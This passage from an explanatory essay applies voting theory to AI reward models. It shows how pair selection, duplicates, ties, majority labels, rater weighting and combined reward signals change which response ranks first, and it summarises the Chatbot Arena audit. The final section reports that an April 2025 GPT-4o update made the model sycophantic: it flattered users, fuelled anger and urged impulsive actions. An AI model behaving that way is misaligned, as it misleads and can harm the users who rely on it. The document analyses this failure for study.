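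We can draw only limited conclusions about people in general from the theorem. The Luce model gives each pair the same probabilities as a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the weights. When the weights differ, a reward model can represent the whole population's preferences perfectly, and the cycles arise because a few raters are a noisy sample of that population. Using more raters per comparison would then be a remedy, but an expensive one when there are thousands of responses that differ only slightly in quality.

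One response can also beat all the others even when those others form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which the fourth beats the others by 53, 52 and 51 per cent while the other three form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit would rank the fourth response first if all four appeared equally often. The chance of such a winner also falls towards zero as responses are added, but much more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely.

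### Why elections are a poor guide

Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles among parties in national elections. But elections have few parties and many voters, whereas a language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, and only a few raters may see each one.

Even if cycles are rare, there can be many of them when there are many options. Suppose sets of three responses cycled as rarely as sets of three parties did, about five times in 8,000. Twenty responses contain 1,140 such sets and would have fewer than one cycle on average, while a hundred responses contain 161,700 and would have about a hundred cycles. This is only an illustration, since there is no particular reason to expect responses to cycle at the same rate as parties.

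Responses probably also differ in more ways than parties do. One may be more accurate, another shorter, a third kinder or more cautious, and raters can weigh these qualities differently. No common scale like left–right orders most raters' preferences. Parties occupy only a few positions, but a language model can produce responses that fall between them, much as McKelvey's setter can propose any policy.

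Raters' rankings, however, are unlikely to be as random as those in Liu, Long and colleagues' theorem. Raters who compare two answers to an arithmetic problem will presumably agree even more than voters do. Cycles seem most likely for prompts where several good answers differ in style or values.

### Cycles in AI preference data

Pásztor and colleagues looked for cycles in their HelpSteer2 preferences. For each prompt they took 20 responses, five from each of four models, and treated the five attributes as voters. One response beat another if it scored higher on at least three attributes. They found cycles for 57 per cent of the prompts.

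The voters here are criteria, not people, as in May's example of a person who prefers whichever option wins on more criteria. The result suggests that cycles can easily arise when a reward depends on several qualities, but it doesn't show how often raters' majority preferences cycle. The result also depends on the five fitted reward models, which agreed with the human ratings on only 59 to 78 per cent of held-out comparisons. Errors in their scores could create some cycles and hide others.

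The total of almost 19 million cycles means little, because about 94 per cent of them involved ten or more responses, and a single set of 20 responses can contain an enormous number of such long cycles. More than three quarters of the prompts had fewer than ten cycles of any length. If the rankings on the five attributes had been random, each prompt would have had about 79 three-response cycles alone. The rankings evidently agree a good deal, though not enough to avoid cycles.

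Developers increasingly use AI systems in place of human raters, and a single AI judge can contradict itself. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several AI judges compare four responses to each prompt in all six pairs. GPT-5.2's choices formed a cycle for 5.0 per cent of the prompts, and DeepSeek-V3.2's for 8.2 per cent. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 62.5 per cent of the time, so these judges were fairly consistent.

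The rate of cycles also depended on the wording of the instructions, varying between 2.3 and 6.7 per cent with another judge, Qwen3-32B. The judge was least accurate with the wording that produced the fewest cycles, at 77 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for the wording that produced the most. Liu, Zhang and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead a judge to declare more ties, which leaves fewer judgments that could form a cycle. A low rate of cycles is therefore not enough to show that a judge is good.

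Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute these cycles mainly to random error and propose removing the judgments that conflict with the best overall ranking. In their simulations, 85 per cent of the judgments removed were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all judgments. But the simulations assume that a true ranking exists. If a cycle comes from people who want different things, the method would discard some of their preferences as noise. They acknowledge that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, and that their method may then remove valid judgments.

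### What the reward model can distinguish

Whether a reward model has to deal with a cycle also depends on which responses it can tell apart. It turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation always get the same score.

Dong and colleagues divide the gap between a reward model's loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. The first is the information lost when the representation merges responses that raters distinguish. The second is the loss added by fitting the remaining preferences to a single scale. They show that a more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it exposes cycles that a cruder one hides.

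The paper illustrates this with a cycle of three responses, each beating the next by a two-thirds majority. If the first and third responses have the same representation, the reward model compares only two kinds of response, and no cycle is visible. If all three have different representations, the cycle appears. The best fit gives all three responses equal scores in both cases, so its predictions are as wrong in one case as in the other.

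Dong and colleagues tested the idea on people's ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and comparisons of AI responses. As the representation grew more detailed, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest somewhere in between. The second part can rise even when majorities don't cycle. If 60 per cent prefer A to B, 60 per cent B to C and 60 per cent A to C, there is no cycle, but a Bradley–Terry model that fits the first two figures predicts 69 per cent for the third.

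The finding that total loss was lowest at an intermediate level of detail is weak evidence that developers should prefer cruder representations. A reward model with a more detailed representation can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores as before, so with unlimited data, a perfect fit and no limits on the scores, more detail could never increase the total loss. The increase must come from a failure of one of these conditions, such as limited data or imperfect fitting. Developers' choice of representation still determines which of the raters' disagreements can affect the scores at all.

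## Which responses are compared, and how often

Developers also decide which pairs of responses raters see, and how often they see each pair. If raters' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, any set of comparisons that linked all the responses, directly or through others, would eventually produce the same scores, and this decision would affect only how quickly they became accurate. But when raters disagree in a way that the model cannot fit, the choice of pairs can decide which response comes first.

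### A missing pair in a cycle

Suppose raters divide equally between the three rankings from the earlier cycle, so that two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Pásztor and colleagues use this population to show what happens when raters compare A with B and B with C, but nobody compares A with C.

The fit can then match the data perfectly. A response that wins two comparisons in three scores ln 2, or 0.69, above its rival, so A scores 0.69 above B, B scores 0.69 above C, and A scores 1.39 above C. The model therefore predicts that 80 per cent of raters prefer A to C, although only 33 per cent do.

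| Pair nobody compares | Order of scores | Prediction for the missing pair | Raters' actual preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C | 80% prefer A | 33% prefer A |
| A and B | B, C, A | 80% prefer B | 33% prefer B |
| B and C | C, A, B | 80% prefer C | 33% prefer C |

To put a response first, developers only have to leave out the comparison it would lose. All three responses still appear in front of raters, and because the fit is perfect, nothing in the data hints at a problem. (Pásztor and colleagues write that all annotators prefer A to B and B to C, but then everyone would also prefer A to C and there would be no cycle. Their own table has majorities, which are all the example needs.)

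Developers can change which response comes first without dropping the pair completely. If raters compare A with C half as often as they compare the other two pairs, A still comes first, 0.34 above C. If they compare A with C twice as often, C comes first, 0.27 above A. The three responses tie only when all three pairs appear equally often, which will rarely happen in a real data set unless someone arranges it.

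A committee chair gets the same result by choosing which option to hold back until the last vote. Committee members can at least notice that the chair never held a vote between A and C, but raters who see one pair at a time cannot tell that a pair is missing.

### What a third response is worth

The designers' choice also matters when there is no cycle. Suppose users ask for personal advice, and raters compare a frank answer (X), a measured answer (Y) and an evasive answer (Z). A share p of the raters rank them X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them Y, Z, X. If p is 60 per cent, X beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. Everyone prefers Y to Z. The preferences are also single-peaked, with Y in the middle.

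Under the usual fit, scores follow the Borda count, so X scores higher than Y if X wins a larger share of its comparisons against the candidate mix. Here d is the share of Z in that mix, and a comparison between two responses of the same kind counts as half a win for each.

- When the opponent is X or Y, X does better than Y by p − 0.5. Against an X, for example, X wins half the time and Y wins 1 − p of the time.
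- When the opponent is Z, Y always wins and X wins p of the time, so Y does better by 1 − p.

X therefore scores higher if (1 − d)(p − 0.5) is greater than d(1 − p). This simplifies to p > 0.5 + d/2.

| Share of Z in the candidate mix | Support X needs to outrank Y |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% |
| 20% | more than 60% |
| 33% | more than 67% |
| 50% | more than 75% |

With 60 per cent support, X comes first if Z makes up less than 20 per cent of the mix, and Y comes first if Z makes up more. Under the formula, designers can offset one percentage point of raters' support for X by adding two percentage points of Z to the mix. With a thousand raters, raising Z from 10 to 30 per cent of the mix helps Y as much as persuading a hundred of X's supporters to switch to Y.

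When the three kinds of answer are equally common, Y scores 0.31 above X. The model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer Y to X, but only 40 per cent do. Nobody ranks Z first, and including it in a series of pairwise majority votes would not change the outcome.

Designers cannot make Z win this way. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so Y gets the higher score whatever the mix of comparisons. This depends on the reward model being able to give each response its own score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues that a reward model with a linear scoring formula can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the other. One set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, so the most common kinds can outweigh a unanimous one.

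The exchange rate depends on how differently the two leading responses do against the third. In the example of 21 raters, B and C do equally well against A, but B beats D unanimously while C beats D by only 14 to 7. C beats B by 11 to 10. If A makes up a quarter of the candidates, B outranks C once D's share exceeds 5 per cent.

Developers can set d without deliberately choosing it, because if they sample candidates from the base model, d is how often that model gives evasive answers. The base model's response frequencies then determine both what each response is compared with and the probabilities from which training starts. The winner may also change between rounds, because training makes Z rarer. If developers sample a second set of candidates from the trained model, the same raters may put X ahead of Y.

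### Choosing pairs to save effort

Engineers usually treat the choice of pairs as a question of efficiency. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe random pairing with a Bradley–Terry fit as standard practice and look for a more efficient method. Their best method, adapted from Swiss chess tournaments, works in rounds and favors pairs whose outcome is uncertain, since a comparison that everyone would judge the same way adds little information.

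A simulation tested the methods on 100 items, each with a hidden true value, and measured how well their estimates matched the true values. The proposed method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to be more accurate. But the simulation assumes that every item has one true value and that disagreement is noise, so the choice of pairs cannot favour anyone for long.

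When raters want different things, the same way of saving money can change which response wins. Everyone prefers Y, the measured answer, to Z, the evasive one, so a rule that avoids predictable comparisons would soon stop pairing them. In the remaining data, X would beat both Y and Z by 60 to 40, and would come first however common Z was. A developer who adopted the rule to save money would have replaced Y with X, which in this example is the majority's choice, though that would not have been the reason for the change.

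### Near-duplicate responses

A language model often phrases the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants in a set of candidates may reflect how developers sampled and filtered them as much as what raters want. Exact copies are easy to find and merge, but paraphrases are harder to find and can change the result.

Suppose a pool of ten candidates has five frank answers, four measured ones and one evasive one. The evasive share is 10 per cent, so X comes first with 60 per cent support. If the model adds two rewordings of the evasive answer, the share rises to three in twelve, or 25 per cent, and Y comes first. Rewording the measured answer would have the opposite effect. Extra copies of Y make Z a smaller part of the mix, which helps X. (In the earlier Borda example, copying an option helped it because every voter ranked the copy just below the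 original. Here raters have no preference between the variants.)

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define precisely what it would take to avoid this. When developers add a response very close to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all the other responses should hardly change. They prove that the standard fit fails this test even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, response a wins 53 per cent of its comparisons and b wins 50 per cent. After they add a copy of a third response, c, b wins 53.5 per cent and a only 51 per cent. The majorities in that example form a cycle, but duplicates can also change the winner without a cycle, as in the case of the evasive answer.

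Their remedy is to give each response a weight and multiply each comparison's loss by the weights of its two responses. They use numerical features of each response's text to represent it as a point in a space, so that similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data.

On a unit square with responses at three of the corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Now add a near-copy of the last response at (0.9, 1). The original keeps 0.025 and the copy takes 0.395, so together they have 0.42 where the original alone had 0.375, and the other two lose a little. The closer the copy, the smaller the change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit meets their definition, under several conditions:

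- Each rater's opinion has to change gradually as responses move through the space. This could fail for two pieces of advice that differ by the word "not", if the features barely register the difference.
- Raters must compare every pair often enough for the win rates to be accurate. In practice a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison, and Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first.
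- Developers have to choose the space and the way of measuring distance. The fit also includes a small penalty on extreme scores.

They illustrate the problem with a reward model for answers to one request, "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and also played the raters. It played three types of rater, with these orders of preference:

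- 40 per cent ranked romance first, then art, then food.
- 30 per cent ranked food first, then romance, then art.
- 30 per cent ranked art first, then food, then romance.

For a second dataset, the model also wrote descriptions focused on restaurants, which raised the share about food from about a third to about a half. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. The standard fit gave the highest average score to romance on the original dataset and to art on the second, while the weighted fit barely changed.

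If the simulated raters followed their instructions, 70 per cent preferred art to food but only 40 per cent preferred romance to food. Adding food descriptions therefore helped art more than romance, which explains the switch. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that they built this case to illustrate the problem, and that it does not show how common such duplicates are in real data.

The weighted fit stops the number of paraphrases from deciding the result, but third responses still matter. It ranks responses by a weighted win rate, so the threshold formula still applies, with d now the share of the space nearest to evasive answers. If the chosen features spread evasive answers over a wide area, d is large and Y wins. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that developers using this method don't need to detect duplicates but must specify which responses count as close.

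### Who writes the options

Raters can only choose between the responses they are shown. Suppose some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the base model never writes the religious reply, no number of comparisons will reveal that anyone wants it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and set out to measure how often such gaps occur.

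The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, with four responses to each. Three responses were hand-picked, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one balanced. The fourth was an ordinary response from Meta's Llama model. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security ("survival") to self-expression.

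In all five countries, people's choices were spread widely over both scales. Zhang and colleagues had 21 leading models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o classified the answers. In English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and only 41 per cent of the participants had preferences within the range the models covered. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models leaned the other way in Hindi. The main analysis may overstate the gap between people and models, because it leaves out every case in which a participant preferred the ordinary Llama response.

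The gap also appears in the sets of responses that raters compare. When a model wrote four independent answers to a prompt, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained at least one answer with traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one with survival values. Zhang and colleagues then asked a single model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". This raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction did not name any values.

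They also tested whether developers could train a model towards each end of the two scales using different sets of candidates. They used prompts from PRISM, an existing data set of people's conversations with chatbots, and four common methods of steering or training a model. With independently written candidates, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance. With deliberately varied candidates from one model, the fine-tuning methods succeeded 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The varied sets helped even with secular values, which the models already favoured, because a rater can't express a preference on that scale when both answers are secular.

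GPT-4o replaced human raters in these training experiments and also judged the results. The experiments are therefore good evidence that uniform candidates hide a consistent judge's preference, but weaker evidence of how well the method would recover real people's preferences.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied method to build Community Alignment, a public data set with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same candidate responses. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, so it cannot show how people disagree about the same responses.

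Adding variety, however, also changes the proportion of each kind of answer in the pool. If developers replace a pool in which evasive answers are rare with one that has equal numbers of frank, measured and evasive answers, the frank answer needs 67 per cent support to come first instead of a little over 50. The varied pool lets raters who like evasive answers say so, but it also helps those who prefer measured ones. Anyone who wants a varied pool has to decide how common each kind of answer should be.

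The form of the question also affects the ranking. In Community Alignment, people picked the best of four responses, and each choice counts as three comparisons that the chosen response won, with no record of how the other three compare. If everyone sees the same four responses and a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons, the scores rank the responses by first choices alone, which is plurality rule. With the 21 raters from the earlier example, A would get the highest score even though most of them rank it last.

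### Unequal sampling on a public leaderboard

Few outsiders can see how often each response appears in a company's private training data. Public chatbot rankings are easier to examine, and they use the same kind of fit. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of them, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, with AI models in place of responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the site using records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. They disclose this and say they began the audit after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals.

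They found that the highest daily rate at which a single model appeared was 34 per cent of all contests for Google and OpenAI, but only 3.3 per cent for the start-up Reka. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Developers had openly released 64 per cent of those 205.

If users' votes followed the Bradley–Terry model, showing a model more often would only make its score more precise. Otherwise, a model that appears in many contests acts like the evasive answer, because every other model has to face it. A model that takes part in 34 per cent of contests fills 17 per cent of the places. If users were divided over three models as raters were over the three kinds of advice, with this model in the place of Z, one of the other two would need more than 58.5 per cent support head-to-head to outrank the other. This is a worst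 case, since real users are unlikely to divide so neatly. Retiring a model can also reorder the rest, as D's withdrawal did under the Borda count.

Some providers also had more control over which of their models appeared in the ranking. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private test versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, and found that providers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. To test how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, so a provider that can publish only its best score can gain from luck alone. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The gain from testing many versions is less certain, because Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 100 points for ten versions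 in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Developers whose models appear more often also learn more about what users like. By the audit's estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 openly released models together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70 per cent Arena data, it won 49.9 per cent of its comparisons on a test that closely tracks the site's rankings, compared with 23.5 per cent for a version trained without Arena data. The Arena data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks.

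## Weights, label rules and ties in reward training

After raters compare the responses, developers decide whether to keep split votes, how much weight to give each rater, how to treat ties, which features of a response can affect its score, and how to combine several reward models. Each of these choices can change which response ranks first, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

In the earlier example of frank (X), measured (Y) and evasive (Z) answers, 60 per cent of raters rank them X, Y, Z and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X. When the three answers are equally common, the usual fit puts Y first, although X is the Condorcet winner.

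### Split votes and majority labels

If ten raters compare X with Y and six choose X, developers can train on all ten votes or on a single label that X is better. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use majority labels and treat the minority's votes as noise. Using majority labels to fit the reward model replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

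| Response | Comparisons won (split votes) | Contests won (majority labels) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 2 |
| Y | 70% | 1 |
| Z | 20% | 0 |

Y comes first with split votes, and X comes first with majority labels. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with three colours instead of answers, to argue against the Borda result.

When there is a Condorcet winner, majority labels also stop the candidate mix from deciding who comes first. X wins both of its contests, so adding evasive answers no longer helps Y. (Since X now wins every comparison, developers have to penalise extreme scores or stop the fitting early to give it a finite score.)

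A drawback of majority labels is that they count a one-vote win as much as a landslide. In Mackie's lopsided cycle of 99 voters, each option wins one contest, two of them by a single vote and the third by 98 to 1. With majority labels, an even mix of the three pairs gives all three options the same score, while fitting to the split votes puts Z first and X last.

The number of raters who judge each pair can also change which response comes first. Suppose developers ask a new panel about each of many prompts like this one, keep only the panel's majority choice, and fit one reward model to all the prompts. A panel of three, drawn at random from the 60–40 population, chooses X over Y 64.8 per cent of the time, and a panel of five 68.3 per cent of the time. With an even mix, X needs more than 66.7 per cent to come first, so Y comes first with panels of three and X with panels of five. The developers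 may have picked the panel size to fit a budget.

Dong and colleagues cite a result that the ordinary fit respects majorities when a single rater labels each comparison, presumably because that rater's choice is then the majority. Across many similar prompts, though, these single labels together form split votes again.

Developers also use majority voting with AI judges. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its own model as a judge on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with an agreed better answer. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking the majority of six judgments raised its accuracy from 87.0 to 89.6 per cent. Voting works well here because the judge's errors partly cancel out. DeepSeek also used voting for feedback on open-ended questions. Because all six votes come from one judge, they can remove its inconsistency but not its preference for certain kinds of answer.

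Labels can also leave out how strongly people feel. In MultiPref, a public data set, raters can mark a response as clearly or only slightly better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counted either mark as one vote. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer X and 40 clearly prefer Y. X wins if each preference counts as one vote, but Y wins by 80 to 60 if a clear preference counts as two. Meta once required a wider gap between two responses' scores when raters had a stronger preference, but dropped the requirement because it helped less and less as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

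### How much each rater counts

With an even mix, X comes first only if its supporters hold more than two thirds of the total weight. They are 60 per cent of the raters, so counting each of them as 1.4 people would be enough. In a group of 100 raters, they would then hold 84 of a total weight of 124, or 68 per cent.

Such a weight can arise without anyone setting it deliberately. If the fit counts every comparison once, a rater who completes 140 comparisons has 1.4 times the influence of one who completes 100. Unequal workloads can also help Y. When evasive answers make up 10 per cent of the mix, X needs 55 per cent of the weight to come first. If Y's supporters each complete a quarter more comparisons than X's, X's share falls to 54.5 per cent and Y comes first.

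People whom developers never recruit have no weight. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that developers have mostly found raters through online labour platforms and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. Suppose 70 per cent of a system's users share the X, Y, Z ranking but only 60 per cent of the hired raters do. With an even mix, Y comes first, although a representative panel would have put X first. Conitzer and colleagues suggest recruiting raters by adapting the methods used to choose members of citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected elect representatives to rate on their behalf.

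An expert's judgment of a medical claim is better evidence than a stranger's, so a developer who wants correct answers should give it more weight. That reason doesn't apply to whether advice should be frank or measured. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* pooled MultiPref's ordinary and expert workers, which gives an expert's vote on a factual question the same weight as anyone else's.

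### What to do with ties

Raters often find two responses equally good. Suppose developers compare responses A and B a hundred times each with the same reference response, and never with each other. A wins 30 comparisons, loses 10 and ties 60. B wins 68 and loses 32.

| Treatment of ties | A's share of wins | B's share of wins | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 75% | 68% | A |
| Count half a win for each side | 60% | 68% | B |

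Whether to drop the 60 ties depends on what raters mean by them. If raters press "tie" when they haven't read closely, the ties carry no information and dropping them is sensible. If they press it because they find the two responses equally good, dropping the ties discards the main fact about A, that it is usually no better than the reference.

Developers can also give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that do this, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). Each adds a parameter that controls how likely ties are. If all pairs share one value of it, both models put B first here. Davidson's model does so because its fit matches each response's wins minus its losses, which is 20 for A and 36 for B. When responses face the same opponents, this difference always ranks them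 in the same order as half credit does.

*Reward Lightning* (2026), on training a fast video generator, reports that a reward model ignoring ties often gives tied videos quite different scores, as if raters had clearly preferred one. The paper instead uses a version that models ties, with the tie parameter set to 5. In Rao and Kupper's formula, this means two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also analyses how leaving ties out of the model biases estimates of preference strength.

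Votes on Chatbot Arena show how much the treatment of ties can matter. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimated the margin by which users preferred one model to the other in each well-sampled pair, then took the 10th percentile of those margins. It was 0.133 when ties were dropped, 0.105 when each tie counted as half a win for each model, and 0.093 when every tie counted against the same side. Detecting a margin of that size nine times out of ten takes 186, 300 and 385 judgments respectively. Ties are most common between closely matched models, so dropping them makes close contests look more decisive than they are.

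*RENEW* (2026), by contrast, found that leaving ties out or counting them as half made a small and inconsistent difference. It trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzles, using comparisons from a simulated judge that prefers the more accurate prediction. But those comparisons were based on a right answer and never contradicted each other, so there was little disagreement for the treatment of ties to distort.

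Some ties result from how responses are scored. *IRPM* (2026) used an AI judge that scores one response at a time against a rubric, and the judge gave both responses the same score in 8.2 per cent of pairs. Averaging eight scores for each response cut this to 0.47 per cent.

Developers sometimes remove near-ties before training. For the helpfulness reward model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek had an AI judge assess each pair of responses four times, averaged the results, and kept only the 66,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. Meta also filtered out examples with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. These filters save effort and remove noise, but they also favour a response like A, which is usually about as good as the alternative and does well in the few comparisons that remain.

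### Equal scores and the base model

Training shifts probability towards responses with higher scores, and shifts more of it when β is larger and the penalty for diverging from the base model is lighter. Training doesn't change the relative frequencies of responses that have the same score.

In the three-voter cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an even mix gives all three options the same score. Suppose the base model gives A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. The trained model does the same whatever β is, so the outcome in effect depends on the base model, even though two thirds of raters prefer C to A.

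Majority labels can produce such a tie even when almost all raters agree on one of the comparisons. Suppose the base model gives Mackie's X 70 per cent of the time, Y 20 per cent and Z 10 per cent. With majority labels and an even mix, the trained model still gives X 70 per cent of the time, although 98 of the 99 voters prefer Z to X. With split votes, it gives Z about 95 per cent of the time when β is 5, but still gives X 45 per cent of the time when β is 1.

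An even mix is rare, however. If developers sample the responses in the three-voter cycle from this same base model, A appears in most comparisons, which helps C, the response that beats it. C then wins 58 per cent of its comparisons, A 52 per cent and B 40 per cent, so C gets the highest score. The base model's sampling still determines which response wins, but the winner is no longer the one it produces most often. Once training has made C common, a second round of sampling would favour B, which beats C, and a third could bring back A. Repeated training could therefore go round the cycle much as a committee can, and the final result would depend on the number of rounds.

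### Features that can affect the score

So far each response could have any score, but a real reward model calculates the score from features of the response, and these limit the rankings it can produce. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example in which three responses have values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. If the score is the feature times a weight, only two of the six possible rankings are available, one for a positive weight and one for a negative weight.

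For the three kinds of advice, the choice of feature therefore decides the ranking. If the feature is bluntness, with Z at 0, Y at 1 and X at 2, Y can never come first, and the best fit ranks the answers X, Y, Z. If the feature is length, and the frank answer is the shortest and the measured one the longest, the best fit ranks them Y, Z, X. Everyone prefers Y to Z, which pulls the fit towards longer answers strongly enough to put the evasive answer above the frank one, although only 40 per cent of raters agree with that order. The raters, their votes and the even mix are the same in both cases.

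*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward model that adds up features with fixed weights can override a unanimous preference even when each rater's own ranking follows from such a sum and raters compare every pair equally often. Under the same conditions, the fitted model can also contradict a majority ranking that it could have produced. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that it can be corrected.

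Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four responses are enough. An example along these lines uses two features, directness and detail:

- P has 2 units of directness and 1 of detail.
- Q has 1 unit of each.
- R has none of either.
- S is almost the same as R, but very slightly less direct and slightly more detailed. The gain in detail is a fifth larger than the loss in directness.

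Two thirds of raters want as much directness and detail as possible and care about both equally, so they rank the responses P, Q, S, R. The other third want as little directness as possible and ignore detail, so they rank them S, R, Q, P. Everyone prefers S to R.

The best fit gives directness a little more than twice the weight of detail. With these weights, S scores below R because it loses more from being less direct than it gains from being more detailed. The majority's own weights would produce the majority's ranking, but the fit has only two weights to set, and the large, disputed differences between P, Q and the other two determine them. R and S are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

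Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest, and must produce a ranking of this weighted kind, violates a unanimous preference in some cases. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can occur with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters.

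They also find that choosing the right comparisons is a partial remedy. If the differences between compared responses point equally in all directions and are the same size, the fit respects unanimous preferences under some further conditions, but can still contradict a majority. Developers choose the pairs, so they could try to bring their data closer to this ideal.

These theorems prove that bad cases exist. Large reward models usually learn their features as well as the weights, so the theorems are weak evidence about how often a production system overrides a consensus. Nasipuri and colleagues tested a different way of fitting the weights, using real preference data with labels from each annotator. Their weighted reward model contradicted unanimous or majority preferences 16 per cent less often than the Bradley–Terry fit, so some of the Bradley–Terry violations could have been avoided without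 adding features.

### Combining several reward models

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and then need a rule for combining their scores. Meta published an unusually explicit rule in *Llama 2* (2023). On prompts that its developers had tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses, only the safety score counted, which made the safety model a dictator in Arrow's sense on those prompts. On other prompts, the safety score counted if it was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score counted otherwise.

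The choice of threshold can change which response wins. Suppose one response to an untagged prompt scores 0.14 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.16 and 0.30. With the threshold at 0.15, the first is judged on safety and the second on helpfulness, so the second wins by 0.30 to 0.14. With the threshold at 0.10, both are judged on helpfulness, and the first wins by 0.90 to 0.30. Meta chose 0.15 after testing how well it filtered unsafe responses. In that test, 89 per cent of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe ones.

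The rule also compares numbers on different scales. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would rank below one with a safety score of 0.14, although the rule treats the second as unsafe.

Separate reward models remain common. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, and its helpfulness model on comparisons by an AI judge. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system that uses a helpfulness model trained on annotators' preferences, a safety model trained on experts' judgments, and a signal from users. When different groups of people supply each reward, the weights on the rewards also determine how much each group counts.

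Equal weights on rewards from different groups need not give the groups equal influence, because a group that agrees more among itself produces larger gaps between scores. Suppose annotators prefer a candid answer to a flattering one by 60 to 40, while users prefer the flattering one by 90 to 10. Separate Bradley–Terry fits put the candid answer 0.41 ahead on the annotators' reward and the flattering answer 2.20 ahead on the users'. If developers add the two scores, the flattering answer wins. The annotators' reward would need more than five times the weight of the users' for the candid answer to come first.

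### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has publicly described a case in which the balance between reward signals went wrong. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions two days later, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

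OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and acknowledges that their relative weighting shapes how the models behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably amplified the effect because they can favour agreeable answers.

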